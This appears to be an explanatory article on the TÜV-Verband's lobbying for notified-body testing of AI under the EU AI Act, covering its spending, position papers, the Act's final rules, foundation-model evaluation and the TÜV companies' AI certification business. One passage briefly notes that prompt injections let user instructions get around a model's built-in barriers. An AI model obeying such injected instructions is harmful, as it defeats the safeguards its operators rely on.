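# The TÜV-Verband's lobbying for independent AI testing under the EU AI Act

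## The TÜV-Verband, its lobbying budget and how the EU tests products

The TÜV-Verband is the association of Germany's TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plant and certify many kinds of products. Since 2021 it has lobbied over the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence that came into force in August 2024. It wants independent testing organisations, instead of the companies that build AI systems, to check the riskiest systems before they go on sale. Its members are such organisations and would earn money from this rule. That is a good reason to check the association's arguments against evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the rule a bad idea.

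### The association and its members

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. The first of these associations inspected steam boilers, which sometimes exploded. TÜV SÜD traces its history to 1866, and TÜV NORD to a Hanover association of 1873. In 1877, 80 boiler operators in the Rhineland founded their own inspectorate, according to TÜV Rheinland. By 1900, 28 associations with 273 engineers oversaw 89,000 boilers across the German Empire. Inspectors eventually took on lifts, pressure vessels, power plants and motor vehicles as well.

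The companies' joint association used to be called VdTÜV. It still published under that name in October 2020, when Xinhua's *Most German companies want artificial intelligence regulated* (2020) covered one of its surveys. By September 2022 it was appearing before the Bundestag, the German parliament, as the TÜV-Verband. According to TÜV NORD, the association and the companies jointly own the TÜV trademark, which only a German technical inspection association or one of its subsidiaries may use.

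In June 2026 the association had 14 member organisations, according to its entry in the German federal lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The association belongs to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), whose older profile of it, *Members*, names TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and the smaller TÜVs of Thuringia and Saarland, and puts their combined turnover at around €5 billion a year and their workforce at over 45,000. Another old profile, GlobalAutoRegs' *Association of Technical Inspection Agencies*, also counts as members industrial companies that support the association's aims. The association has offices in Berlin and Brussels.

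Leading figures from the large TÜV companies head the association's presidium, or governing board. As of August 2026, Dirk Stenkamp of TÜV NORD is its chair. The deputies are Michael Fübi and Patrick Vollmer, whom the Lobbyregister's 2026 entries list as chief executives of TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD respectively. The chair has moved between the three firms. Johannes Bußmann of TÜV SÜD held it in early 2024, and Fübi held it in October 2025. Joachim Bühler, the presidium's executive member, runs the association and speaks for it in public.

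The TÜV-Verband's stated tasks include representing its members' interests to politicians, ministries and the public, and unselfishly serving the common good in technology. The argument over AI testing is largely about whether the association can do both at once.

### How EU product testing works

The association's proposals for AI follow a model that the EU already uses for machines, medical devices and many other goods, which EU lawyers call the New Legislative Framework. A law first sets requirements in fairly general terms, for instance that a machine must not injure its operator. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting them, even if others get involved later.

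Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, supply the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the product meets the law unless someone shows otherwise. Manufacturers don't have to use the standard, but proving compliance another way usually takes more work. VDMA, which represents Germany's machine builders, complains that standards often take too long to develop and that the process lacks transparency.

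Next comes conformity assessment, the check that must happen before sale. For many products the manufacturer does this alone. It tests the product, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. This is self-assessment, or "Module A" in the language of EU product law. (The AI Act's term is "internal control".)

Manufacturers cannot assess riskier products on their own, and a notified body has to take part. According to Team-NB (2025), an association of notified bodies, such a body may examine the design, the production, the technical documentation, or the company's whole quality system, with periodic audits. "Third-party testing" can therefore mean reading files and auditing procedures as well as running trials on a product. This matters for AI because people may expect the term to mean weeks of laboratory tests on a model.

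ZVEI, which represents the electrical industry, pointed out in *Ensure adequate transition periods* (April 2023) that a growing number of EU laws and bills, including the AI Act, require assessment by a notified body where the Commission has not cited a harmonised standard or the manufacturer has not applied one. ZVEI, whose members would have to wait for certificates, warned that testing organisations have capacity for regular demand but not for a large number of products that all need assessment by the same date. A late standard can therefore delay manufacturers and bring the TÜV companies more orders.

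There are real delays with AI. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the November proposal to amend the Act, cited missing harmonised standards and slow progress in designating authorities and testing organisations.

To become a notified body, a testing organisation must apply to the notifying authority of the member state where it has its seat, under Article 29 of the AI Act, which DATUREX's *Application of a conformity assessment body for notification* reproduces. It must describe the types of AI system it wants to assess and attach its accreditation certificate, if it has one. In Germany the national accreditation body, the DAkkS, issues these certificates after examining whether the organisation is competent. The member state then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The TÜV-Verband's *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden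 EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026) treats accreditation as one of the pillars of the system.

The manufacturer pays for the assessment, which the TÜV-Verband presents as an advantage. Its paper *Strengthening market surveillance* (2026) argues that such assessments reduce the burden on the state and let market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, concentrate on problem cases. The paper cites an official EU report on border controls, which found that authorities checked only 82 products per million in 2024. Such a low rate supports the case for catching bad products earlier. But the paper is mainly about the large number of cheap parcels from online shops, so the figure is weak evidence about software that sorts job applications or reads X-rays.

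The association's argument omits a conflict of interest. A tester who depends on manufacturers' fees has a reason to keep them happy. Accreditation and designation are meant to limit this, since an organisation that approves bad products risks losing its status and therefore its testing business.

The AI Act connects AI to this system in two ways. An AI system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification; the Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025) sets out the provisions. An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists existing product laws. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or be the product itself, a condition that the German Bar Association's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on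 the implementation of the AI Act's rules* (2025) quotes from the Commission. That law must also already require third-party testing of the product.

Who checks a system depends largely on the route. In the Act as adopted in 2024, providers mostly assess Annex III systems themselves. For biometrics, however, a provider needs a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards. AI in machines, medical devices and similar Annex I products goes through the product's existing procedure, so a notified body is involved anyway.

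### What the association spends on lobbying

Anyone who wants to influence federal legislation in Germany has to register, except churches and representatives of employers and employees, as heise online's *Lobbying* explains. The TÜV-Verband has had an entry in the Lobbyregister since January 2022. Its figures for 2022 are in the version of February 2024, those for 2023 in the version of April 2025, those for 2024 in the version of October 2025 and those for 2025 in the version of August 2026.

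| Financial year | Declared spending on lobbying | Declared lobbying staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €1,560,001 to €1,570,000 | 21 to 30 people |
| 2023 | €1,350,001 to €1,360,000 | 6.12 full-time posts |
| 2024 | €1,100,001 to €1,110,000 | 5.92 full-time posts |
| 2025 | €1,120,001 to €1,130,000 | 6.33 full-time posts |

Staff numbers appear to drop sharply after 2022 because the unit changed from people to full-time posts. In its 2026 entry, the association names 25 people who lobby directly, including Stenkamp and Fübi. They share the 6.33 posts, so on average each spends about a quarter of a working week on lobbying.

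The TÜV-Verband's spending on lobbying in Germany fell by roughly 28% between 2022 and 2025, the years in which the EU negotiated the AI Act and then reopened it. The figures don't show how much of the money went to AI or whether AI was a priority, because the association declares one total for everything it lobbies on in Germany. Its 2026 entry lists 39 policy fields, from road traffic and nuclear energy to food safety, and 64 legislative files.

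The Lobbyregister does show which AI files the association works on and with what aim. In the entry *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2026), the association asks for workable implementing rules and the highest possible level of protection. *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2026) concerns the German law that puts the Act into practice, and *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2025) deals with the approval of automated vehicles.

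The Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) has the most candid title. The full version includes the phrase "im Sinne der Prüfstellen", meaning that the association is evaluating the proposal in the interest of the testing bodies.

The budget is substantial but not huge by the standards of German lobbying. heise online puts total declared spending at around a billion euros across 7,164 entries, an average of about €140,000 each. The TÜV-Verband declares about eight times that average. Its budget is small compared with its members' turnover, at about 0.02% even on the old figure of €5 billion.

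Those members are also the main funders, and the association lists membership fees first among its sources of income. AWADO's *Bericht über die freiwillige Abschlussprüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025* (2026), the auditors' report, records a 3% rise in the fees of ordinary members and a loss of €452,000 for 2025, partly because of an office renovation.

None of this measures lobbying in Brussels, where the AI Act was written. The German register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, while the EU has its own Transparency Register for organisations that lobby its institutions. The German law can exclude much of an association's work. BVEG, another German association, calculated in *Lobbytransparenz* (2024) that only 11.2% of its spending counted as lobbying under that law. It said the law did not cover its contacts at European and regional level, much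 of its public relations or its work on technical rules.

The share may well be different for the TÜV-Verband, but it also runs a Brussels office, belongs to the German standards institute DIN and commissions opinion polls. The German figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much it spends on lobbying the EU institutions or how many people it employs to do so. Adding a figure from the EU register to the German one would also be a mistake, because both could include the cost of the same position paper if it went to both Berlin and Brussels.

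Lobbyists' meetings are harder to trace in Berlin than in Brussels. According to heise online, lobbyists in Germany do not have to publish every meeting, though since 2024 the register has included their aims and the statements they submit. In January 2025 the Commission began publishing minutes of lobbyists' meetings with around 1,500 of its officials, up from 400, according to Euronews (2025). How useful the minutes are depends on how much detail officials include.

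### Position papers, hearings and polls

The association usually lobbies through position papers. On 7 June 2024, for example, it sent a two-page paper on medical devices to committees and members of the Bundestag and to six federal ministries. Its papers on AI include *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), written for the final negotiations between the EU institutions. It also contributes to parliamentary hearings. For one on 26 September 2022, it sent the Bundestag's digital committee *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), which answers the committee's questions. In 2026, it also used an open letter during the dispute over AI in regulated products.

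The association uses polls to reach a wider audience. Xinhua reported that 90% of the 500 German companies in its 2020 survey, published under its old name, wanted AI regulated to clarify questions of liability. Stenkamp, then the association's president, used the survey to call for a legal framework. Trade media readily cover this material. *TÜV-Verband e.V*, BigData-Insider's list of its coverage of the association, includes a TÜV study on AI training from May 2024 and a piece on consumers' low trust in AI policy from that December.

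The clearest AI example is a poll that the polling firm Forsa conducted for the association at the end of 2024, with a representative sample of 1,001 people. According to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*, 45% of respondents had little trust and 23% had no trust that government policies in Germany and Europe would "limit potential negative effects of AI technologies through laws and regulations". Asked whether they had ever heard of the EU AI Act, 72% said no.

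Germany's governing coalition had just collapsed, but Bühler took the results as a reason to still implement the AI Act quickly. Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany* reported the same demand, that the country should not wait for its next government. The poll only weakly supports this. People who doubted that politicians can control AI were not asking for a particular law, and most of them had never heard of the AI Act. Neither question mentioned testing, so the answers are no evidence that the public wants independent bodies to do it.

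## The AI Act negotiations: independent testing for high-risk AI and foundation models

The European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, already divided Annex III as the final Act does. Article 43 left points 2 to 8, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, to self-assessment. It required a notified body only for biometric identification, in point 1, when the provider had not applied harmonised standards.

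The TÜV-Verband wanted a notified body involved in all of these cases. It said so in 2021 and 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council worked out their positions, and again in 2023, when Parliament and the Council were negotiating a common text with the Commission in the "trilogue".

### The association's demands

The association's August 2021 paper, by Sebastian Steinbach and Johannes Kröhnert, criticised the draft for treating AI inside products as high-risk only if existing law already required third-party testing of the product. Most of those laws predate the AI Act and don't cover AI. A manufacturer could therefore add AI to a fairly harmless product, make it more dangerous, and still stay outside the strict rules. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues cited the paper in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), which criticised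 the finished law for the same flaw. All four work for the accreditation body DAkkS but don't speak for it.

ZVEI (2021) held the opposite view, that laws such as the Machinery Directive and the Medical Devices Regulation already cover the risks of AI in products. Jacobs and colleagues found that this is only partly true. The new Machinery Regulation requires third-party testing for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, but most other product laws have no comparable requirement.

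In its September 2022 statement to the Bundestag's digital committee, the TÜV-Verband used AI-based toys as its example of a product that would escape the Act's high-risk requirements. Toys were not the best example. Many avoid third-party testing only because the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in such products should count as high-risk anyway, since part of Article 43 would otherwise be pointless. Their clearest example of a gap is custom-made medical devices, most of which need no outside assessment even when they could contribute to a patient's death. The AI in them therefore avoids the requirements too.

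The 2022 statement was mainly about who should do the testing. The association asked that a notified body assess every high-risk system, including those in public services, and proposed striking self-assessment (Module A) from Article 43(1)(a). Taken literally, this amendment would have left self-assessment in place for most of the systems it was aimed at, because Article 43(1) covers only biometrics, while Article 43(2) covers hiring, credit and other uses. The surrounding text makes clear that the association meant to change both paragraphs. The association also objected that the Czech Council presidency had deleted the duty to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

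By July 2023 the Council and Parliament had both kept self-assessment. The TÜV-Verband's *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) rejected it again and criticised a new proposal from Parliament. The proposal would have let a provider notify the authorities that its system was not high-risk after all, and the authorities would have had three months to decide. The association feared that providers would use this to evade the high-risk rules and that the authorities would struggle to meet the deadline.

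The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 November 2023* (2023) reported that the negotiators had agreed to keep exemptions for Annex III systems, which would not be high-risk if they performed a narrow procedural task or merely improved the quality of human work. In its own position paper, the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA (2023) warned that opt-outs could lead to unequal treatment of similar products.

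In its July paper, the association also asked that notified bodies generally have access to everything they need for an assessment, such as source code and training and validation data, so that they would not have to rely on the provider's own account. Parliament and the Council wanted to restrict this access. The association replied that notified bodies already have to protect intellectual property and trade secrets. It supported Parliament's proposal to limit certificates to four years, because AI systems change quickly. It also insisted that a trial in a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop AI under an authority's supervision, could not replace the assessment.

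### How good are the arguments?

The association's simplest argument is that a provider assessing its own system also wants to sell it, whereas a notified body neither builds nor uses the system and works under state supervision. However, the provider pays the notified body, so not everyone would call that body independent. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) notes that some definitions of an independent audit rule out any financial relationship, while others allow paid auditors who manage their conflicts of interest.

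Their paper, from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, calls for mandatory third-party audits. Two of its nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a TÜV company, so the paper is not disinterested. But it does offer evidence that internal checks fail, citing a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. Outsiders, not the system's operators, exposed the problem.

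The paper's other main case, a US lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, is weaker. The paper treats the court's "conditional certification" as confirmation that the software discriminated, but the court had only let an age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. Neither case involved a notified body, so they support outside scrutiny in general, including by journalists and researchers, more than the kind that the association's members sell.

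On competence, the association pointed to accreditation and said its members know from other industries that manufacturers often lack the skills or equipment for a full assessment. The lawmakers were not convinced, and Recital 125 of the Act, adopted in 2024, limits third-party testing of AI outside products "at least in an initial phase", on the grounds that professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and that such AI poses different kinds of risk.

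This worry is reasonable, because an inspector who knows how a lift cable fails doesn't necessarily know how to tell whether a hiring tool disadvantages older applicants, which takes statistics and some discrimination law. The association had partly conceded the point in 2022, when it wrote that turning ethical principles into practical tests needed more work from lawmakers and standards bodies. But the recital doesn't show that providers are any better at this. It supports building up expertise, and it offers little evidence on whether self-assessment works in the meantime.

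The association also argued that because EU law already requires a notified body for lifts and many medical devices, it should require one for AI that can threaten people's safety or privacy. However, Jacobs and colleagues show that several product laws let manufacturers assess certain products, including some categories of machinery that the law singles out, without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. EU product law is therefore a precedent for the draft's rule on biometrics as well as for the association's blanket requirement.

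Copying old procedures can also produce poor tests of AI. Some of these procedures involve examining a product once, without ever auditing the company's quality management system (its internal processes for design, testing and monitoring). Jacobs and colleagues consider this inadequate for systems that keep learning or are hard to predict, because much depends on how the provider handles later changes.

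Finally, the association made the commercial argument that independent tests would create trust and turn "AI made in Europe" into a mark of quality. silicon.eu's *Making AI Regulation Ambitious and Future-Proof* cites a TÜV-Verband survey in which 86% of Germans favoured mandatory testing of the quality and safety of AI systems. In another, the association's *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI*, 83% wanted regulation of AI. The 86% is better evidence than a general wish for regulation, but it doesn't show who people want to do the testing, and self-assessment under the Act is mandatory too. If a certificate helps to sell a product, many providers should be willing to buy one voluntarily. The case for compulsory testing therefore has to rest on the people a system harms, who are often not its customers, as when an employer's software rejects a job applicant.

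### Cost, capacity and missing standards

In its draft, the Commission estimated that verification would cost suppliers of high-risk AI €3,000 to €7,500, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average system worth about €170,000. The market did not exist yet, but if these estimates are roughly right, the cost matters mostly to small companies. The association suggested public funding to help them, which would also have meant taxpayers covering part of the fees its members charge.

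A more serious objection is that testing bodies may lack capacity. Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a statement by the German digital industry's association, warned that they must not become a bottleneck, as it believed had happened under the Medical Devices Regulation, slowing innovation and harming patients. DIHK (2026), which represents the chambers of commerce, feared that late designation of testing bodies would delay certification of Annex I products and the external checks for biometrics. Both groups have members who would prefer to avoid the delay and expense of testing. But their concerns were about the Act as adopted, which requires far fewer outside assessments than the TÜV-Verband had asked for. The TÜV-Verband's proposal would have added to the testing bodies' workload by also requiring assessments in hiring, education, credit and several other fields.

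Harmonised standards were still pending in 2026, according to Jacobs and colleagues. Their absence hampers both outside testing and self-assessment, because a provider without a standard has to decide for itself what "accurate" or "robust" requires. TÜV AUSTRIA also complained in 2023 that the standards committees had retreated to the position that real guarantees of how an AI system functions were unrealistic and too complex. If they did, even a conscientious notified body might mostly check whether the provider's procedures and paperwork are in order.

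The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society in the EU and does not sell testing services, shared the association's main demand. Its opinion *KI-Verordnung* (2021) recommended third-party assessment for all high-risk AI.

Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, was more moderate. Its *Compliance with AI-rules* (2022) proposed mandatory outside assessment for any Annex III system unless the provider complied with all relevant harmonised standards, in which case the provider could choose whether to involve an outside body. The federation also wanted lower fees for small and medium-sized providers and a right to voluntary assessment at any level of risk.

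This would have extended the rule for biometrics to the rest of Annex III, and it fits EU product law better than the association's version does. Its weakness is that, with no standards ready, nearly every provider would have needed a notified body at the start, when there were the fewest notified bodies.

### Three systems under both sets of rules

The Act of 2024 and the TÜV-Verband's proposal differ most in how they treat a tool that sorts CVs and ranks applicants. Hiring is in point 4 of Annex III, so under the Act the provider assesses the tool without a notified body. The provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation and confirms that the design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The exemption for narrow tasks doesn't apply, because it excludes systems that profile people. Under the proposal, a notified body would examine the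 quality management system and the documentation, with access to the training data, and issue a certificate for up to four years. The procedure for notified bodies in Annex VII also includes continuing surveillance of the quality system, which self-assessment lacks.

For example, a company may sell face-recognition software that identifies people in camera footage for a private operator, where the law permits this. If the company fully applies harmonised standards, it can choose between self-assessment and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The association wanted to abolish this choice. Its proposal would change the result only once harmonised standards exist, because until then the Act also requires a notified body.

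An AI system that looks for tumours on X-rays is diagnostic software, so it generally needs assessment by a notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation. Article 43(3) adds the AI Act's requirements to that same assessment. The association would have kept this arrangement, and even asked that one quality management system be enough for both laws. Its demand to reassess the product laws would have mattered for other devices, such as the custom-made ones that currently do not need outside assessment.

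### Foundation models

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission's draft. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for all providers of foundation models, the large models behind such systems, but let the providers do the assessment themselves because testing bodies lacked the expertise.

In its July paper, the TÜV-Verband welcomed basic duties for every foundation model and wanted particularly risky models to count as high-risk. It said notified bodies should test any models that lawmakers judged "highly critical". The association admitted that comprehensive tools for testing foundation models did not exist, because there were no specific legal requirements or standards. It argued that this was a problem for any assessment, including the provider's own, and did not justify leaving assessment entirely to the provider. It said a transition period would give standards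 bodies and testers time to prepare.

This answer is partly right, because missing tests do weaken self-assessment, and lawmakers could have created demand for expertise by requiring outside tests from a later date. But a developer starts with large advantages over an outsider, because its staff trained the model, know its unusual behavior and have the computing power to run experiments on it. The association didn't explain how its members would catch up, and it left lawmakers to define "highly critical".

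The dispute that followed was about whether to have binding rules at all. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), negotiators had been moving towards stricter duties for more powerful models when Germany, France and Italy changed course in November under pressure from their own AI companies. The German AI Association (2023) described the choice as between the three governments' "mandatory self-regulation" and the duties Parliament wanted for every developer.

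Bitkom backed the governments on 5 December. It argued that effective risk assessment is impossible because developers can't foresee all the uses of their models, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The first claim is too broad, since a developer can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack without knowing who will ask it to.

The TÜV-Verband's demand was thus stricter than anything the two main camps proposed, as even Parliament had opted for internal assessment. The association also published a Forsa survey for ChatGPT's first anniversary. According to Aussiedlerbote's *One year of ChatGPT*, 37% of the 1,008 respondents had used the chatbot. This showed how fast the technology had spread.

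The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Bitkom (2023) complained that it went too far on generative AI. Even so, the Act does not require a notified body to assess any general-purpose AI model. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The Act presumes a "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider may use its own testers or outside ones. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

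The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing. Signing is voluntary, but providers can use the code to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories with systemic-risk models must use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. They may also skip it if they searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any, though they must then account for the added uncertainty.

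The code therefore reflects much of the association's case for outside scrutiny of the riskiest models. But the evaluators don't have to be notified bodies, so specialised research groups can do the work instead of TÜV companies.

### The demands and the text of 2024

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can still extend third-party testing to the other Annex III systems through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure, though Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) presents this power as limited to cases where providers apply no harmonised standards or common specifications, but the wording that Berendt and colleagues quote from the article contains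 no such limit. Berendt and colleagues want the German government to press for a delegated act now. However, the duties for these systems don't yet apply, so the Commission has no record of self-assessment under the Act to judge.

The final text may match a demand in the table below for reasons other than the association's lobbying. For example, Parliament had proposed four-year certificates before the association endorsed them.

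| The association's demand | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Notified body for every Annex III system | Self-assessment for points 2 to 8. Notified body for biometrics unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications. The Commission can extend third-party testing under Article 43(6). |
| No opt-out from high-risk status | Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those for narrow procedural tasks. The provider decides, documents its reasons and registers the system. |
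| Reassessment of product laws for the risks that AI adds | No such duty. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product already needs third-party testing. |
| Access to source code and training data | Full access to training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary. Access to the model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other means have failed. |
| Certificates valid for four years | At most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, with renewal after reassessment. |
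| New assessment after a substantial modification | Required, except for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. |
| No presumption of conformity from a regulatory sandbox | No such presumption, but notified bodies and authorities must take sandbox reports into account. |
| One quality management system per product | Providers can build the Act's requirements into an existing system. |
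| Notified bodies for "highly critical" foundation models | No notified bodies. Providers evaluate models with systemic risk, and the AI Office can carry out its own evaluations. |

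## The TÜV companies' business in AI testing

The TÜV companies have built an AI testing business even though the AI Act of 2024 gave them far less compulsory work than their association had asked for. Most of this testing is voluntary for customers so far, but the business would put the companies in a good position if lawmakers later required more outside assessments.

### The TÜV AI.Lab

TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded the TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture in October 2023, according to EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*. The deal on the AI Act followed two months later. The Berlin company, whose chief executive is Franziska Weindauer, develops measurable criteria and test methods for AI. Criteria for accuracy, for example, specify which errors to count, what data to test on, and how many errors are acceptable.

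The lab also helps develop standards and contributes to the compliance work of EUSAiR, an EU project on regulatory sandboxes. People who have tried to test AI systems are useful on a standards committee because they know what can be measured. But the lab's owners have an interest in standards that require a lot of testing, while manufacturers have the opposite interest.

Dirk Stenkamp of TÜV NORD, who now chairs the association's presidium, said in heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs* that no single test method solves all the problems. He said nothing yet prevents prompt injections, in which a user's instructions get around a model's built-in barriers. He also called AI a "marketing hype" that would not last and said the size of the real market remained to be seen.

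The AI.Lab also takes part in lobbying. It and the association published *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, which calls for independent testing of the most capable models. The lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) contributed to the dispute over AI in regulated products. The lab isn't a neutral research institute, though its technical work may still be good.

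The lab and TÜV SÜD offer the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool that gives companies a first idea of how the Act classifies their system or model. This helps small firms that can't afford a lawyer. It is also a sensible way to find customers, since a company that learns its product is high-risk may well want to pay for advice or an assessment.

### What the certificates attest

In 2025 TÜV SÜD began selling a voluntary conformity certificate to manufacturers who want an outside opinion before the compulsory procedure. It confirms that a product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements, so two certified products may have passed quite different checks. TÜV SÜD also reviews what the manufacturer needs for the technical documentation under Article 11. The certificate doesn't replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE mark.

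TÜV SÜD overstates the legal need for its services in its announcement. It tells manufacturers that a notified body must verify the conformity of AI products "in higher risk classes". That is wrong for most Annex III systems, which providers assess themselves.

TÜV SÜD also introduced a test mark that year for low-risk AI, which faces no legal testing requirement. The mark was first used for driverless transport vehicles in warehouses and factories, and for algorithms that save energy by controlling automatic sliding doors. TÜV SÜD writes a test programme for each application, covering areas such as energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. The mark shows that a product passed TÜV SÜD's own programme and is not evidence that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

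The TÜV companies are moving to a common AI certification scheme, whose development the association announced in September 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*. Eleven weeks later, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* said that the pilot phase was complete and that regular operation would begin in 2027. The scheme is meant to cover everything from factories to advice on nursing care, but it had only three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege.

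Customers can choose between three certificates, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes:

| Certificate | What the TÜV companies check |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a particular use and how the provider limits them, using documents and on-site audits |
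| AI Assurance | In addition, selected properties of the system itself, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs |

Based on this description, only AI Assurance clearly includes attempts to make an AI product fail, but a customer who sees "TÜV-certified" on any AI product might assume that someone had tried this. Hesse similarly says that a certificate has to show what the tester examined and can't guarantee error-free AI.

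The launch came with a Forsa poll of 1,009 people. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published by *manage it*, reports that 73% considered voluntary AI certification important. For reliable safety checks, 55% trusted independent testing organisations most, and 6% trusted manufacturers most. This poll supports the association's case better than its earlier ones because it concerns who should do the testing. But it measures trust, not whether the tests work, and Germans know the TÜV name from decades of car inspections.

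### Notified bodies under the AI Act

No TÜV company appears to have become a notified body under the AI Act so far. When TÜV SÜD launched its voluntary certificate, it said that the procedures for designating such bodies were still under way. In the press release *KI-MIG* (2026), dated 10 July, the TÜV-Verband was still asking Germany to set up its notification processes quickly. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, took up its central role under the Act only at the end of that month, according to *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). Other countries were late too. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, delays in national conformity assessment systems helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

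Two of the TÜV companies' competitors sought accreditation early. DEKRA, another large German testing company, obtained accreditation for AI biometric systems from the Dutch Accreditation Council and described itself as the first laboratory with accreditation under the Act. BSI, the British standards and testing company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council in March (BSI, 2026). Both companies also need designation by a member state before they can issue certificates under the Act.

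TÜV Rheinland asks in the Lobbyregister that existing notified bodies be allowed to extend their designation to AI instead of going through a second, separate procedure. This would save time and reduce the shortage of testers. It would also favour established firms, and regulators would have to make sure that a body with long experience of medical devices or machines has the skills to judge a machine-learning system.

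### What compulsory testing could be worth

TÜV SÜD reported revenue of about €3.4 billion for 2024, TÜV Rheinland more than €2.5 billion and TÜV NORD more than €1.5 billion, or roughly €7.5 billion in total. TÜV SÜD divides its reported revenue into industry, mobility and certification, so its AI income doesn't appear separately.

The table therefore estimates the value of the association's main demand, that a notified body assess every Annex III system. It uses the Commission's 2021 forecast of €3,000 to €7,500 per assessment and two illustrative numbers of systems, since nobody has a reliable count. It assumes that each system is assessed once every four years, the maximum life of a certificate, and that the TÜV companies get a third of the market.

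| | Smaller market | Larger market |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Assessments per year | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Total fees per year | €7.5 million to €18.8 million | €37.5 million to €93.8 million |
| TÜV companies' share | €2.5 million to €6.3 million | €12.5 million to €31.3 million |

Even the highest figure for the TÜV companies is about 0.4% of the three groups' revenue. The companies could earn much more in the first year. If all 50,000 systems needed a certificate at once and there were enough testers, a third of the fees would come to as much as €125 million.

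The biggest uncertainty is the price. At €1,500 a day, €7,500 pays for five days of an expert's time, which seems little for auditing a quality management system, reading the documentation and examining the training data. If an assessment cost €50,000, the larger market would be worth €625 million a year and the TÜV companies' third about €208 million, or nearly 3% of the three groups' revenue. The estimate leaves out follow-up audits, training and preparatory checks, but it counts biometric systems, many of which need a notified body under the Act anyway.

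So the members don't depend on this market, but they have a clear financial reason to want it. Even the lowest estimate of their annual income from it, €2.5 million before costs, is more than twice what the association declares spending on all its lobbying in Germany.

### The members' own lobbying

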